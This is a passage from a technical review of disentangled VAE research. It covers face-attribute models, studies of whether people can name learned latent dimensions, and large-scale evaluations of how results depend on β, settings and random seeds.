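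The method requires labels for which pictures have the attribute, but not for how the attribute varies. Abid and Zou report that they could not fully remove irrelevant features from the face pictures, perhaps because these are correlated with the features of interest. The model also does not strictly prevent s from storing other differences among the target pictures. For sideburns, using only men in both sets would at least remove the most obvious unwanted difference between the sets.

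### Giving facial hair its own subspace

Labels can also be built into the training objective. *Learning Latent Subspaces in Variational Autoencoders* (Klys, Snell and Zemel, 2018) introduced the Conditional Subspace VAE, which reserves two latent dimensions for each labelled attribute. The prior on these dimensions is narrow and centred at (0, 0) for images without the attribute, and wider and centred at (3, 3) for images with it. Two dimensions allow the model to represent different styles of an attribute such as facial hair, which a single yes/no input cannot distinguish.

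The remaining dimensions should contain no information about the label. To enforce this, a second network learns to predict the label from them, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible.

For facial hair, Klys and colleagues selected all the CelebA pictures labelled with a beard, mustache or goatee, and an equal number with none of them. This selection alone helps, because it makes facial hair more common and so raises its λ.

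They edited pictures with each model and measured how often a classifier recognised the intended attribute in the result:

| Model | Glasses | Facial hair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 25.03% | 49.81% |
| Conditional VAE | 96.04% | 88.93% |
| Conditional VAE with label information removed from the code | 95.16% | 88.03% |
| Conditional Subspace VAE | 99.59% | 97.75% |

Klys and colleagues trained the ordinary VAE without labels but used labels for its edits, shifting each code by the difference between the average codes of the two groups. The conditional VAEs received the label as an extra input to the decoder. Most of the gain over the ordinary VAE therefore comes from using labels in training, and the subspace adds about nine percentage points for facial hair.

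These figures show that the edits produce recognisable facial hair, but not that they leave the rest of the face unchanged. Because gender predicts sideburns well, training would push gender out of the general code, and the decoder would have to get it from the sideburns subspace. Adding sideburns to a woman's face might then make the whole face look more masculine. Training only on men would avoid this problem, but the model could then reliably edit only men's faces.

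Supplying labels also means the method can no longer claim to discover attributes without supervision. The β-VAE was appealing because it could find head angle or skin colour without anyone naming them first. With the Conditional Subspace VAE, the user chooses the attribute, labels every picture and assigns the dimensions before training. Its success shows that a VAE can represent facial hair well when given labels, but not that it would have discovered facial hair without them. The model can still discover variation within the labelled attribute, such as different beard styles. It will also learn from labelling mistakes, which are numerous for facial hair in CelebA.

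The contrastive VAE also needs some supervision, because someone has to sort the pictures by attribute. β-TCVAE trains without labels, and people name its dimensions only after training.

### Face models from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has changed the structure of the code or replaced the pixel loss. Dehdarirad and colleagues (2026) represent continuous changes as transformations whose order can matter. For example, turning a head and then changing the light may give a different picture from changing the light first. They represent discrete differences between faces with three separate categorical variables, which have three, four and four possible values.

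The paper compares its new model with CFASL, an earlier VAE that favours transformations whose order does not matter, on CelebA. In the paper's traversals, the new model separated background colour from skin tone and changed hair colour with less effect on the rest of the face. Its Fréchet inception distance (FID) was also better, at 66.3 against 77.6 for CFASL. FID compares generated and real pictures using features from an image-recognition network, and lower is better. The paper also names dimensions for pose and lighting, but none for facial hair.

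Dehdarirad and colleagues compared their model with a β-VAE only on computer-drawn images. On dSprites, their model scored 0.89 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement metric, against 0.60 for the β-VAE. A version trained for just as long without the constraint that ties the decoder to the order of transformations scored 0.83, so most of the gain does not depend on that constraint. A CelebA run took about 18.6 hours on one A100 GPU.

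*IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaces the pixel loss with a network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. It extends InfoGAN by passing random input through a small encoder before it reaches the image generator. A KL penalty limits the information that gets through, as in a β-VAE, and another network is trained to recover the original input from the generated picture. The paper appeared online in 2025 but carries a 2021 conference copyright, and the models it compares date from 2018 or earlier.

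Without a pixel-by-pixel error, how much a detail matters no longer depends directly on its area. Jeon and colleagues show traversals for azimuth, skin tone, gender, smiling, hair length and hair colour, but not for facial hair. Removing the pixel loss was therefore not enough to add facial hair to the attributes they published.

| Model | FID on CelebA | Kim and Mnih's score on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
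| Ordinary VAE | 129.7 | 0.61 |
| β-VAE | 131.0 | 0.69 |
| β-TCVAE | 125.0 | 0.79 |
| FactorVAE | 109.7 | 0.81 |
| InfoGAN | 9.3 | 0.61 |
| IB-GAN | 7.4 | 0.80 |

IB-GAN's images are far more realistic than those of the VAEs, but InfoGAN's are nearly as good, so most of the improvement in realism comes from the adversarial training they share. The limit on information better explains why the disentanglement score rises from 0.61 for InfoGAN to 0.80 for IB-GAN. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE reach about the same level on dSprites without adversarial image generation.

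The drawback of Jeon and colleagues' IB-GAN is that it encodes photographs indirectly. It first estimates the random input that could have produced the photograph, then passes that estimate through its encoder. It is not trained to reconstruct real photographs, so an edited portrait may not preserve the person's identity or small details such as existing sideburns.

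## Whether people can name the learned face dimensions

Most names for face dimensions come from the researchers who trained the model and looked at its traversals. Two studies tested such names more carefully. In one, 300 outside raters answered questions about a β-VAE's dimensions. In the other, two researchers separately labelled the dimensions of a FactorVAE.

### Three hundred raters and 11 dimensions

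Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, trained β-VAEs on 2,100 grey photographs of faces seen from the front. Of the 50 latent dimensions available, the models they showed to raters used 11. The rating went as follows:

1. For each dimension, a rater saw traversals from −3 to 3 for two different faces. The two traversals came from matching dimensions in two separately trained models.
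2. The rater chose the best description of the change from a list of 17 options, one of which was "none of the above".
3. Agreement was the share of raters who chose the most popular option.

Agreement averaged 32.1%, against 11.8% by chance. The chance level is higher than one in 17 (5.9%), presumably because the score counts only the most popular label, and even random choices will favour some label by luck. The best dimension reached 70.5% and the worst 10.9%, slightly below chance. Six of the 11 exceeded 30%.

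People therefore agreed far more than they would by guessing, but on average about two in three did not choose a dimension's most popular label. The labels look more certain in the paper than this level of agreement justifies. It illustrates eight dimensions, each with its most popular label, so at least two of those labels were chosen by 30% of raters or fewer.

Raters disagreed partly because some labels overlap. They split their votes between eye distance and eye size, between hair density and hair length, and among face length, face shape and forehead size. A dimension that stretches the face could reasonably be given any of those last three labels. But raters also split between gender and hair length, and between age and hair density, which are different properties. Such a dimension may have changed both properties, so that raters picked whichever they noticed first. The agreement figure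 alone doesn't show whether raters disagreed because the labels overlap or because the dimension is entangled.

### Where the options came from

The 16 named options were age, gender, ethnicity, smiling, fringe, hair length, hair density, eyebrow position, eye size, eye distance, eye slant, nose size, chin size, forehead size, face length and face shape. None of them was facial hair, so a rater who saw a beard grow along a row would have had to choose "none of the above" or stretch the meaning of "hair density".

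The gap caused no problem in this study because Higgins and colleagues had chosen photographs without facial hair or headwear. For the same reason, the results don't show whether a β-VAE can learn beards or sideburns.

Higgins and colleagues also fitted the options to the model. They started from 46 attributes that *Suspect identification based on descriptive facial attributes*, by Klare, Klum and colleagues, had defined to capture every lasting feature of a face that people can describe. Six pilot raters matched the traversals to these attributes, and the attributes they picked became the options, some of them reworded. The 300 raters therefore chose among names that other people had already found suitable for the same kind of traversal.

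The list probably raised agreement, since it removed synonyms and could draw attention to a change that a rater would otherwise have missed. It may also have lowered agreement where two options overlapped. An open question would have shown which words come to mind unprompted, but someone would then have had to decide which answers mean the same thing. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) used an open question with pictures of objects, asking 12 people to write up to five labels for each dimension.

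No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the face experiment with outside raters. The closest large study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), used objects instead of faces and asked 432 raters only whether each dimension was semantic, visual, both or neither. Even with only four options, raters agreed with the majority label just 65% of the time on average. When the raters were randomly split in half, the two groups chose the same majority label in 57% of splits. Raters who disagreed with a majority label of "visual" most often chose "neither", so people differ on whether a subtle change in texture counts as interpretable.

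### When every dimension must have a name

A program can name dimensions without human raters, but its names may fit poorly. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) used a CelebA model with 512 latent channels. They call it a β-VAE, but they trained it with β = 1, which makes it an ordinary VAE. Their program names every channel after the CelebA label that correlates with it most strongly, even if that correlation is weak.

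Channel 63, for example, is described as one that "primarily encodes" wearing lipstick because its correlation with that label is 0.303. A linear fit to the label therefore accounts for only 9% of the channel's variance (0.303² ≈ 0.09). The channel also has a correlation above 0.9 with 156 other channels. Lipstick fits it best of the 40 available labels but still describes poorly what it carries.

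Chouman and colleagues then used the names to edit faces, following requests such as "add glasses" or "give beard", and had people rate 17 of the edits. On average, raters scored the match between request and result at 2.12 out of 5. They judged that 94% of the edits preserved the person's identity, but they also rated the amount of change at only 2.35 out of 5, and a face that hardly changes is easy to recognise. Chouman and colleagues blame the decoder rather than the choice of channels, but their test can't show whether they are right because they didn't compare these edits with edits to randomly chosen channels.

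### Free labels for 24 dimensions

Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, trained 240 β-VAEs and 240 FactorVAEs on CelebA. They kept the model with the highest unsupervised disentanglement ranking, a score that is higher when copies of a model trained from other random seeds learn the same dimensions. That model was a FactorVAE with 24 dimensions, so its results apply to β-VAEs only by analogy.

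The two authors rated the dimensions themselves. They watched an animated traversal of each dimension for 15 faces that were not in the training data, and each wrote labels without choosing from a fixed list. They named a dimension if both gave it the same label for most of the faces, which happened for 14 dimensions. For two more, only one rater had a consistent label, and they adopted it. They classed the remaining eight as entangled.

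| Part of the picture | Labels (number of dimensions) |
|---|---|
| Light and background | lighting or face width (1), image tone (1), background (2) |
| Head angle | rotation (1), rotation or lighting (1), elevation (1) |
| Hair | parting (1), hair (3), hairline (1) |
| Face | smile (1), skin tone (1), gender appearance (1), face width (1) |

The 16 named dimensions share 13 different names, two of which mention two properties. The smile dimension sometimes also added sunglasses, which Soulos and Isik attribute to celebrities in sunglasses tending to smile. Facial hair is again missing from the names. The raters here could have written "beard", so a fixed list can't be the reason, but one of the eight entangled dimensions may have changed facial hair along with other things.

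Soulos and Isik report that the dimensions also did not seem to represent fine details, such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose, and that it is hard to say whether the model or the data set was responsible. Raters in the β-VAE study did see dimensions that changed the eyes, which hints that the data set may have been responsible. The photographs in that study had a plain grey background, normal lighting and a frontal pose, whereas in CelebA, variations in background, lighting and pose took up seven of the 16 named dimensions. The linear model predicts this order, with larger variations coming before fine details. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies also used different models and very different numbers of pictures.

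### What the unnamed dimensions carry

Soulos and Isik tested whether the eight entangled dimensions held useful information, using published brain scans of four people who had each looked at about 8,000 faces. They fitted a linear map from the model's code to the brain responses, then inverted it to estimate the code of each of 20 test faces from the scans. An estimate counted as correct if it was more similar to the code of the face the person had seen than to the code of another test face, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

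The entangled dimensions alone did better than chance, so they carried information about who was in the picture. Adding them to the eight named dimensions relevant to identity, such as skin tone and face width, did not improve the result. The entangled dimensions therefore seem to have largely repeated the identity information in the named ones. This conclusion applies only to information that the code kept and that survives a brain scan and a linear map.

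A comparison with an ordinary VAE of the same size shows that whether people can name a code's dimensions reveals little about how much information the code contains. Each traversal of the ordinary VAE changed several things at once, but when Soulos and Isik looked for matching combinations of dimensions in the two codes, they found a correlation of 0.92. The codes had a similar geometry and differed mainly in whether single dimensions lined up with changes that a person can describe.

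### Dimensions and neurons

Higgins and colleagues also looked for evidence that does not depend on words. They compared the models with recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of the brain, made while two macaque monkeys looked at the same faces. They predicted each neuron's response from the latent dimensions, using a form of linear regression that sets unhelpful weights to zero. Their alignment score is high when a single dimension contributes most to predicting a neuron's response. This score is Eastwood and Williams's completeness measure, applied to neurons instead of generative factors.

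The β-VAEs scored higher than every alternative, including ordinary VAEs, PCA, face-recognition networks and a model built from hand-placed landmarks. When the team replaced the real neurons with random mixtures of them, the score fell sharply. So the β-VAE's dimensions would not have matched the neurons as well if they had been rotated.

Better disentangled models also matched the neurons better. The correlation between the disentanglement ranking and the alignment score was 0.96 across 400 β-VAEs, trained with ten seeds at each of 40 values of β from 0.5 to 20. The relationship also held among models with the same β, so variation in β alone does not explain it.

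This is good evidence that the dimensions are more than arbitrary axes, but it doesn't confirm that their names are accurate. When the paper describes one neuron as sensitive to gender, "gender" is the label people gave the matching dimension. If that dimension also changes hair length, the neuron may respond to hair length.

The match is also partial. For only about 10% of the neurons, a single β-VAE dimension explained more than half as much of the response as all 50 dimensions of the landmark model. The alignment score doesn't show this, because a neuron that no dimension can predict hardly affects it. Higgins and colleagues say that their model found only a subset of the dimensions needed to describe faces. A data set better suited to the method gave at least twice as many dimensions.

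### How far a label describes a dimension

When people label a traversal, they name the change they notice most in a few decoded faces. If a dimension widens the smile a lot and lightens the skin a little, most people will call it "smile". The label doesn't show whether other dimensions affect smiling too. In Soulos and Isik's model, for example, five dimensions have names related to hair, so no single dimension represents all of it. A traversal also doesn't test the encoder.

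In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether questions about one dimension at a time measure understanding. They compared a plain autoencoder with a decoder driven by the true factors, using simple data including dSprites. In the first task, people saw examples of a dimension at different values and judged whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. Their scores did not reliably separate the two models. On a set of curves, people did better with the entangled autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true-factor decoder (65%). Some participants said they had matched pictures by eye without working out what the dimension meant.

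True factors can also be hard to recognize in static pictures. People did only slightly better than chance at recognizing the rotation of the dSprites shapes, because rotation is circular.

In the second task, people had a slider for every dimension and tried to turn one picture into another. On dSprites, they succeeded 75% of the time with the true factors, 51% with an ordinary VAE and 15% with the autoencoder. Using all the sliders together shows which dimensions interfere with one another, which a row of pictures varying only one dimension may not show.

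Ross and colleagues also collected free-form labels for models of handwritten digits. For one dimension of a β-TCVAE, different people wrote "thickness", "closedness", "0-1" and "2-0". All four labels may fairly describe how the dimension changes different starting digits. Collecting a label from only one rater would have missed this variety.

Automatic tests can check a label against the pictures. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), which deals with sequences, swaps a group of dimensions between two samples and uses a trained classifier to identify which factor changed. A factor such as age or hair colour can occupy several dimensions. For one model, replacing hand-assigned dimensions with automatically assigned ones raised the scores on two tasks from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.67 to 0.71. The gains are small, but they suggest that people can miss some of a factor's dimensions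 when assigning them by hand. The method still needs labels for every factor it tests.

### How a tidy list hides missing factors

All these ratings cover only the dimensions a model has learned. If the code contains nothing about sideburns, raters have no row to look at and don't mark the model down. Losing a factor can even improve the result. Without its worst dimension, the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues tested would have averaged 34.2% agreement instead of 32.1%. If the eight entangled dimensions in Soulos and Isik's model had been inactive, the share with names would have risen from 67% to 100%, though the code would have carried no more information. Joshi and colleagues found the same weakness in a standard disentanglement score.

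Ross and colleagues' slider task has the same problem, because the decoder also produces the target pictures. Details the decoder cannot draw never appear in a target, so a person can complete every trial with a model that has lost them. Losing details may even make the task easier, because the person has fewer distinct pictures to search through.

Finding the features a model misses requires starting from the photographs. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people original faces beside reconstructions decoded from neurons, but asked only which of three reconstructions looked most like the original on first impression, not which features had disappeared. Raters could instead compare each photograph with the model's ordinary reconstruction and mark every difference on a list drawn up without reference to the model, such as Klare and colleagues' 46 attributes, with facial hair added if necessary.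 A probe could then test whether the code contains any trace of the missing features.

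## Thousands of trained models: how far results depend on β, schedule and random seed

Many of the results so far come from one trained model or a few random seeds, and in the Oxford reproduction identical settings gave very different scores. To measure this variation, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained more than 12,000 models under the same conditions for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They raised the total to more than 14,000 in the extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They also proved that no method can disentangle every possible data set from the images alone.

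### The impossibility theorem

Suppose a program draws hearts from two numbers. z₁ sets the horizontal position and z₂ the size, and the two are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂) / √2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Each new number has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ (1 − 1) = 0. Uncorrelated Gaussians produced by a rotation are also independent, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂. A second program could start from u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and draw the same hearts just as often. In that program, changing u₁ alone both moves and resizes the heart. Nobody can tell from the pictures alone which program made them, even though a code that is disentangled for one program is entangled for the other.

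Locatello and colleagues prove that, for any two or more independent factors with continuous values, infinitely many invertible transformations make every new variable depend on every old one yet leave the joint distribution unchanged. To construct one, they convert each factor to a uniform variable and then to a Gaussian, rotate the resulting vector, and reverse the conversions. Replacing the Gaussian prior with another prior that has independent dimensions therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

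The theorem of Mathieu and colleagues concerns the β-VAE objective and doesn't apply when the posterior is diagonal. This one applies to any method trained only on images. With a diagonal posterior, training a β-VAE still favors one code over its rotations, but the images alone can't be used to confirm that the favored code matches the true factors.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for arbitrary data, but a method can still succeed on a particular data set if it has a built-in preference, or inductive bias, that suits those images. A β-VAE, for example, favours dimensions that change the picture in orthogonal directions and by different amounts, so it does well when the true factors do the same. The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent, which is not true of faces, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption.

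Some properties may have no single true set of factors. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, point out that colour can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue. A score based on one description penalises a model that has learned the other.

### How the models were trained

The extended study compares six methods: the β-VAE, capacity annealing (called AnnealedVAE in the study), FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. DIP-VAE penalises correlations between dimensions, in the means in one version and in the sampled codes in the other. The study trains each method at six settings, with 50 seeds per setting on each of eight data sets, for a total of 6 × 6 × 50 × 8 = 14,400 models. Repeating the work would take about 2.9 years on one graphics processor of the time.

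The β-VAE models use β = 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 16. The AnnealedVAE models use final capacities of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 nats, with the original weight of 1,000 and a ramp of 100,000 iterations. Everything else is the same for all models, including the convolutional network, ten latent dimensions and 300,000 training steps.

Four of the data sets are dSprites and three variants of it, one with randomly coloured shapes, one with a noisy background, and one with a background cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The others are Cars3D, SmallNORB, Shapes3D and MPI3D. The range of β is narrow for the colour pictures. Only the highest setting exceeds β = 12, the value that matches the original shapes experiment after normalising.

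### The mutual information gap as a formula

Written out, the mutual information gap is

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [I(z_first; vₖ) − I(z_second; vₖ)] / H(vₖ)

Here K is the number of factors, H(vₖ) is the entropy of factor vₖ, and z_first and z_second are the two dimensions that carry the most information about vₖ. Size in dSprites has six equally common values, so its entropy is ln 6, or 1.79 nats. If the first dimension carries 1.4 nats about size and the second carries 0.5, the score for size is (1.4 − 0.5)/1.79 = 0.50.

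Chen and colleagues computed the information from sampled codes, while Locatello and colleagues used the means for 10,000 images, sorted into 20 bins. Values from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable.

The score can also differ between models whose traversals look about equally clean. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* shows two such models on Shapes3D, with gaps of 0.66 and 0.33. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement measure reverses their order, at 0.77 and 0.94. The two measures can rank models differently because the gap is low when one factor occupies two dimensions, while the disentanglement measure is low when one dimension holds two factors.

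### How much depends on the method, the setting and the seed

Locatello and colleagues predicted each model's score first from its method alone and then from its method and setting together. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the method and setting together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. The extended version of the paper repeats these averages, but the averages from its full table, which adds MPI3D and a seventh score, are 43% and 64%.

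The shares differ widely between data sets. For the mutual information gap they are:

| Data set | Method | Added by the setting | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| dSprites, coloured | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| dSprites, noisy background | 10% | 19% | 71% |
| dSprites on *The Scream* | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 26% | 40% |
| SmallNORB | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 36% | 43% |
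| MPI3D | 45% | 11% | 44% |

On dSprites, choosing a good β or C matters more than choosing between the six methods. When the images have a noisy background, the random seed matters more than either choice. These results depend on which settings the team tried, and a wider range of β would probably have made the setting matter more. But a good run at a bad setting often beat a bad run at a good one, so comparing single runs gives only weak evidence that one method is better than another.

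AnnealedVAE has no stable rank among the six methods. Their score ranges overlap heavily, and none is consistently ahead. The clearest exception is AnnealedVAE's poor performance on the *Scream* pictures, where Wu and colleagues also found that it usually failed. The painted background changes nearly every pixel, so it may use up the early capacity before the shape's position becomes worth encoding. The study tested only the original schedule with its large fixed weight, so these results don't extend to ControlVAE or DynamicVAE.

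The study also found that raising β generally made the dimensions of the sampled codes less dependent on one another, as intended, but made the means more dependent in the β-VAE and β-TCVAE. AnnealedVAE's means were very strongly dependent overall. Nearly inactive dimensions could produce this dependence among the means. For example, one dimension might encode position with a standard deviation of 1 and little noise, while another has a mean equal to 0.05 times the first, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The two means would be perfectly correlated, but the samples would have a correlation of only about 0.05. Most researchers use the means as the code, so penalizing dependence among the samples may not give them the independence they want.

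### Whether good settings transfer

A user with unlabelled photographs might hope to tune β on dSprites and reuse it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* tests this by simulation. The team picked a data set, a score and a seed at random, and found the method and setting that scored best. They then drew a random model from those already trained and checked whether the chosen setting, under a new seed, did at least as well. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen setting matched or beat the random model this often:

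| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| Different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Choosing settings at random would get about 50%. Tuning therefore helps a lot if the data set and the score stay the same, but hardly at all if both change. Good settings transferred consistently only from dSprites to its coloured version.

Consistent with this result, Lang and colleagues recently used a different β for almost every data set in their comparison, from 0.03 for football statistics to 20 for handwritten digits and 150 for CelebA. Some of that range reflects the number of input values and the scale of the reconstruction error, but a single default β is still unlikely to suit every data set.

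Quantities that need no labels were not much help either. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relationship between the disentanglement scores and the reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound on the log-probability or the total correlation. This matters when reading newer papers such as Shi's, which reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error out of ten and acknowledges that this shows the best case rather than the expected one.

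### Choosing a model by agreement between seeds

Duan and colleagues proposed a way to choose without labels, the unsupervised disentanglement ranking (UDR). They reasoned that if a data set has one code that a VAE favours, successful runs should all find it, apart from the order of the dimensions and their signs. Failed runs should be entangled in different ways. The ranking works as follows:

1. Train several models with the same settings from different seeds.
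2. Take two of them and encode the same images with both. Use a linear regression that favours few non-zero weights to predict each dimension of one model from all the dimensions of the other. The size of each weight is the similarity R between two dimensions.
3. Ignore dimensions whose average KL is 0.01 nats or less.
4. For each remaining dimension, square its largest similarity and divide by the sum of its similarities.
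5. Average these values over the active dimensions of both models. A model's final score is the median over its comparisons.

A dimension with similarities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 to the other model's dimensions scores 0.81/1.0 = 0.81. One split between two of them, with a similarity of 0.7 to each, scores 0.49/1.4 = 0.35.

Duan and colleagues tested the ranking on 5,400 models, reusing many that Locatello's team had trained. Its average rank correlation with four label-based scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared models across settings as well as seeds. The label-based scores correlated with one another at 0.67 on average, so the ranking agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Even five comparisons per model gave usable results. *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) later proposed another label-free method,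 which compares how models change during training.

Duan and colleagues describe two weaknesses of their ranking. It cannot identify one good model among many bad ones, because no other model matches the good one. It also doesn't penalise missing factors. Two models that both encode only horizontal and vertical position can match perfectly, and models that learn a subset of the factors often score higher than those that learn them all. Soulos and Isik used this ranking to choose their face model, so they may have favoured a model that encodes fewer attributes.

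### Selected models that learn only some factors

Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, showed how strong this tendency is. They trained a population of 56 settings at once, each with five β-TCVAEs from different seeds. After every pass through the data, they used the ranking to replace the models in the worst fifth of the population with copies from the best fifth, slightly changing the copies' β, learning rate and batch size.

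The top-ranked models reliably separated the factors that change the most pixels, but then learned no others, however long they trained. One had a ranking score of 0.90 but a mutual information gap of only 0.20.

Estermann and colleagues then tried to recover the rest in rounds. After each round, they kept only the images in which the learned dimensions hardly varied and trained a new population of models on those. On dSprites, the models learned the two positions in the first round, size in the second, and rotation and shape in the third. On Shapes3D, they learned the wall and floor colours first. These orders match the pixel distances that Michlo and colleagues measured. Once position hardly varied, the dimensions learned by different models could match only if they captured factors that change the pixels less.

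Finally, the team trained one model on the full data set, using the codes from all the rounds as substitute labels. It scored far higher than earlier unsupervised methods, but on dSprites it learned only size, horizontal position and vertical position. The same happened when they used the true labels to select models by their mutual information gap, so the ranking's failure to detect missing factors can't be the whole explanation. A code with three perfect dimensions already has a gap of 0.6, and the other two factors may be too hard to separate for selection to improve on that.

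On CelebA, seven of the final model's ten dimensions were active. They changed skin colour, background colour, head rotation, hair orientation, haircut, fringe and baldness. Again, none changed facial hair, even though three dimensions were inactive.

In this experiment, β tended to fall during training on both dSprites and Shapes3D when the population was selected with true labels, even though no schedule was programmed. This supports starting with a strong penalty and relaxing it. But it is not direct evidence for raising the capacity, because β weights only the total correlation in a β-TCVAE.

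### Testing the bias in the benchmark images

If the theorem is right, the high scores on standard data sets must come from a match between the models' preferences and the images. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, set out to break that match without touching the factors. This is the test on slightly altered images that followed from their group's work on PCA directions:

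1. Train β-VAEs from several seeds and keep the most disentangled one and the most entangled one.
2. Train another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern should make images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one.
3. Limit the change to 0.1 per pixel on dSprites and 0.175 on Shapes3D, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.
4. Apply the patterns to the whole data set and train new models from ten seeds.

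Each pattern depends only on the image's true factors, so the altered data set has the same factors as before. As a control, the team added random noise of the same strength instead. The table shows the average mutual information gap:

| Model | dSprites: original | dSprites: altered | dSprites: noise | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: altered | Shapes3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
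| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Permutation contrastive learning (PCL) learns from the order of images in a sequence and is not a VAE. Its scores hardly changed, which suggests that the factors could still be recovered. On the altered Shapes3D, the β-VAE scored little better than the 0.06 that a plain autoencoder scored on the original images.

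The evidence from Shapes3D is strong, because noise of the same strength did no harm. The evidence from dSprites is weaker, because noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14 and hurt FactorVAE more than the designed patterns did. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hides factors with little pixel variance, such as rotation. Retuning the models on the altered images helped only at high penalties, where the models began to have fewer active dimensions than there were factors.

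The theorem is therefore compatible with the success of β-VAEs, but that success depends on fine structure in the images, which adding a faint pattern can destroy. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether photographs have this structure. The face models suggest that photographs have it for some factors, since independently trained models repeatedly learn dimensions for head angle and skin colour.

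### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

The seed also matters in recent evaluations, though these are much smaller than the 14,400-model study. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), the disentanglement measure for β-VAEs on dSprites ranged from 0.157 to 0.471 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.129. FactorVAE on Shapes3D varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.031.

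With a standard deviation of 0.13 across seeds, the average scores of two methods run with four seeds each have to differ by more than about 0.18 to stand out from chance. With 50 seeds each, the threshold drops to about 0.05. Many of the published improvements on dSprites are smaller than 0.18.

Vu and colleagues tested a much wider range of β than Locatello's team, with eight values from 1 to 256 and ten seeds for each. On dSprites, Shapes3D and photographs of a real robot arm, the mutual information gap peaked at intermediate values of β and then declined. The decline was largest for the photographs. They also added a penalty on reconstruction error to keep more information in the code, but they accept that this does not solve the problem the theorem raises. Their procedure for choosing the two weights also uses the mutual information gap, which requires labels.

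The choice of method may matter more when the comparison includes methods other than VAEs. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) compares eight methods over ten seeds but omits the plain β-VAE. On MPI3D, FactorVAE averaged 0.15 and β-TCVAE 0.18 on Kim and Mnih's score, close to the 0.14 expected from guessing among seven factors. A diffusion-based method reached 0.62, and the paper's own method 0.71, with standard deviations of 0.07 or less. These gaps are far too large to come from the seed. On Cars3D, however, FactorVAE scored 0.91 and the new method 0.88, so the ranking depends on the data set.
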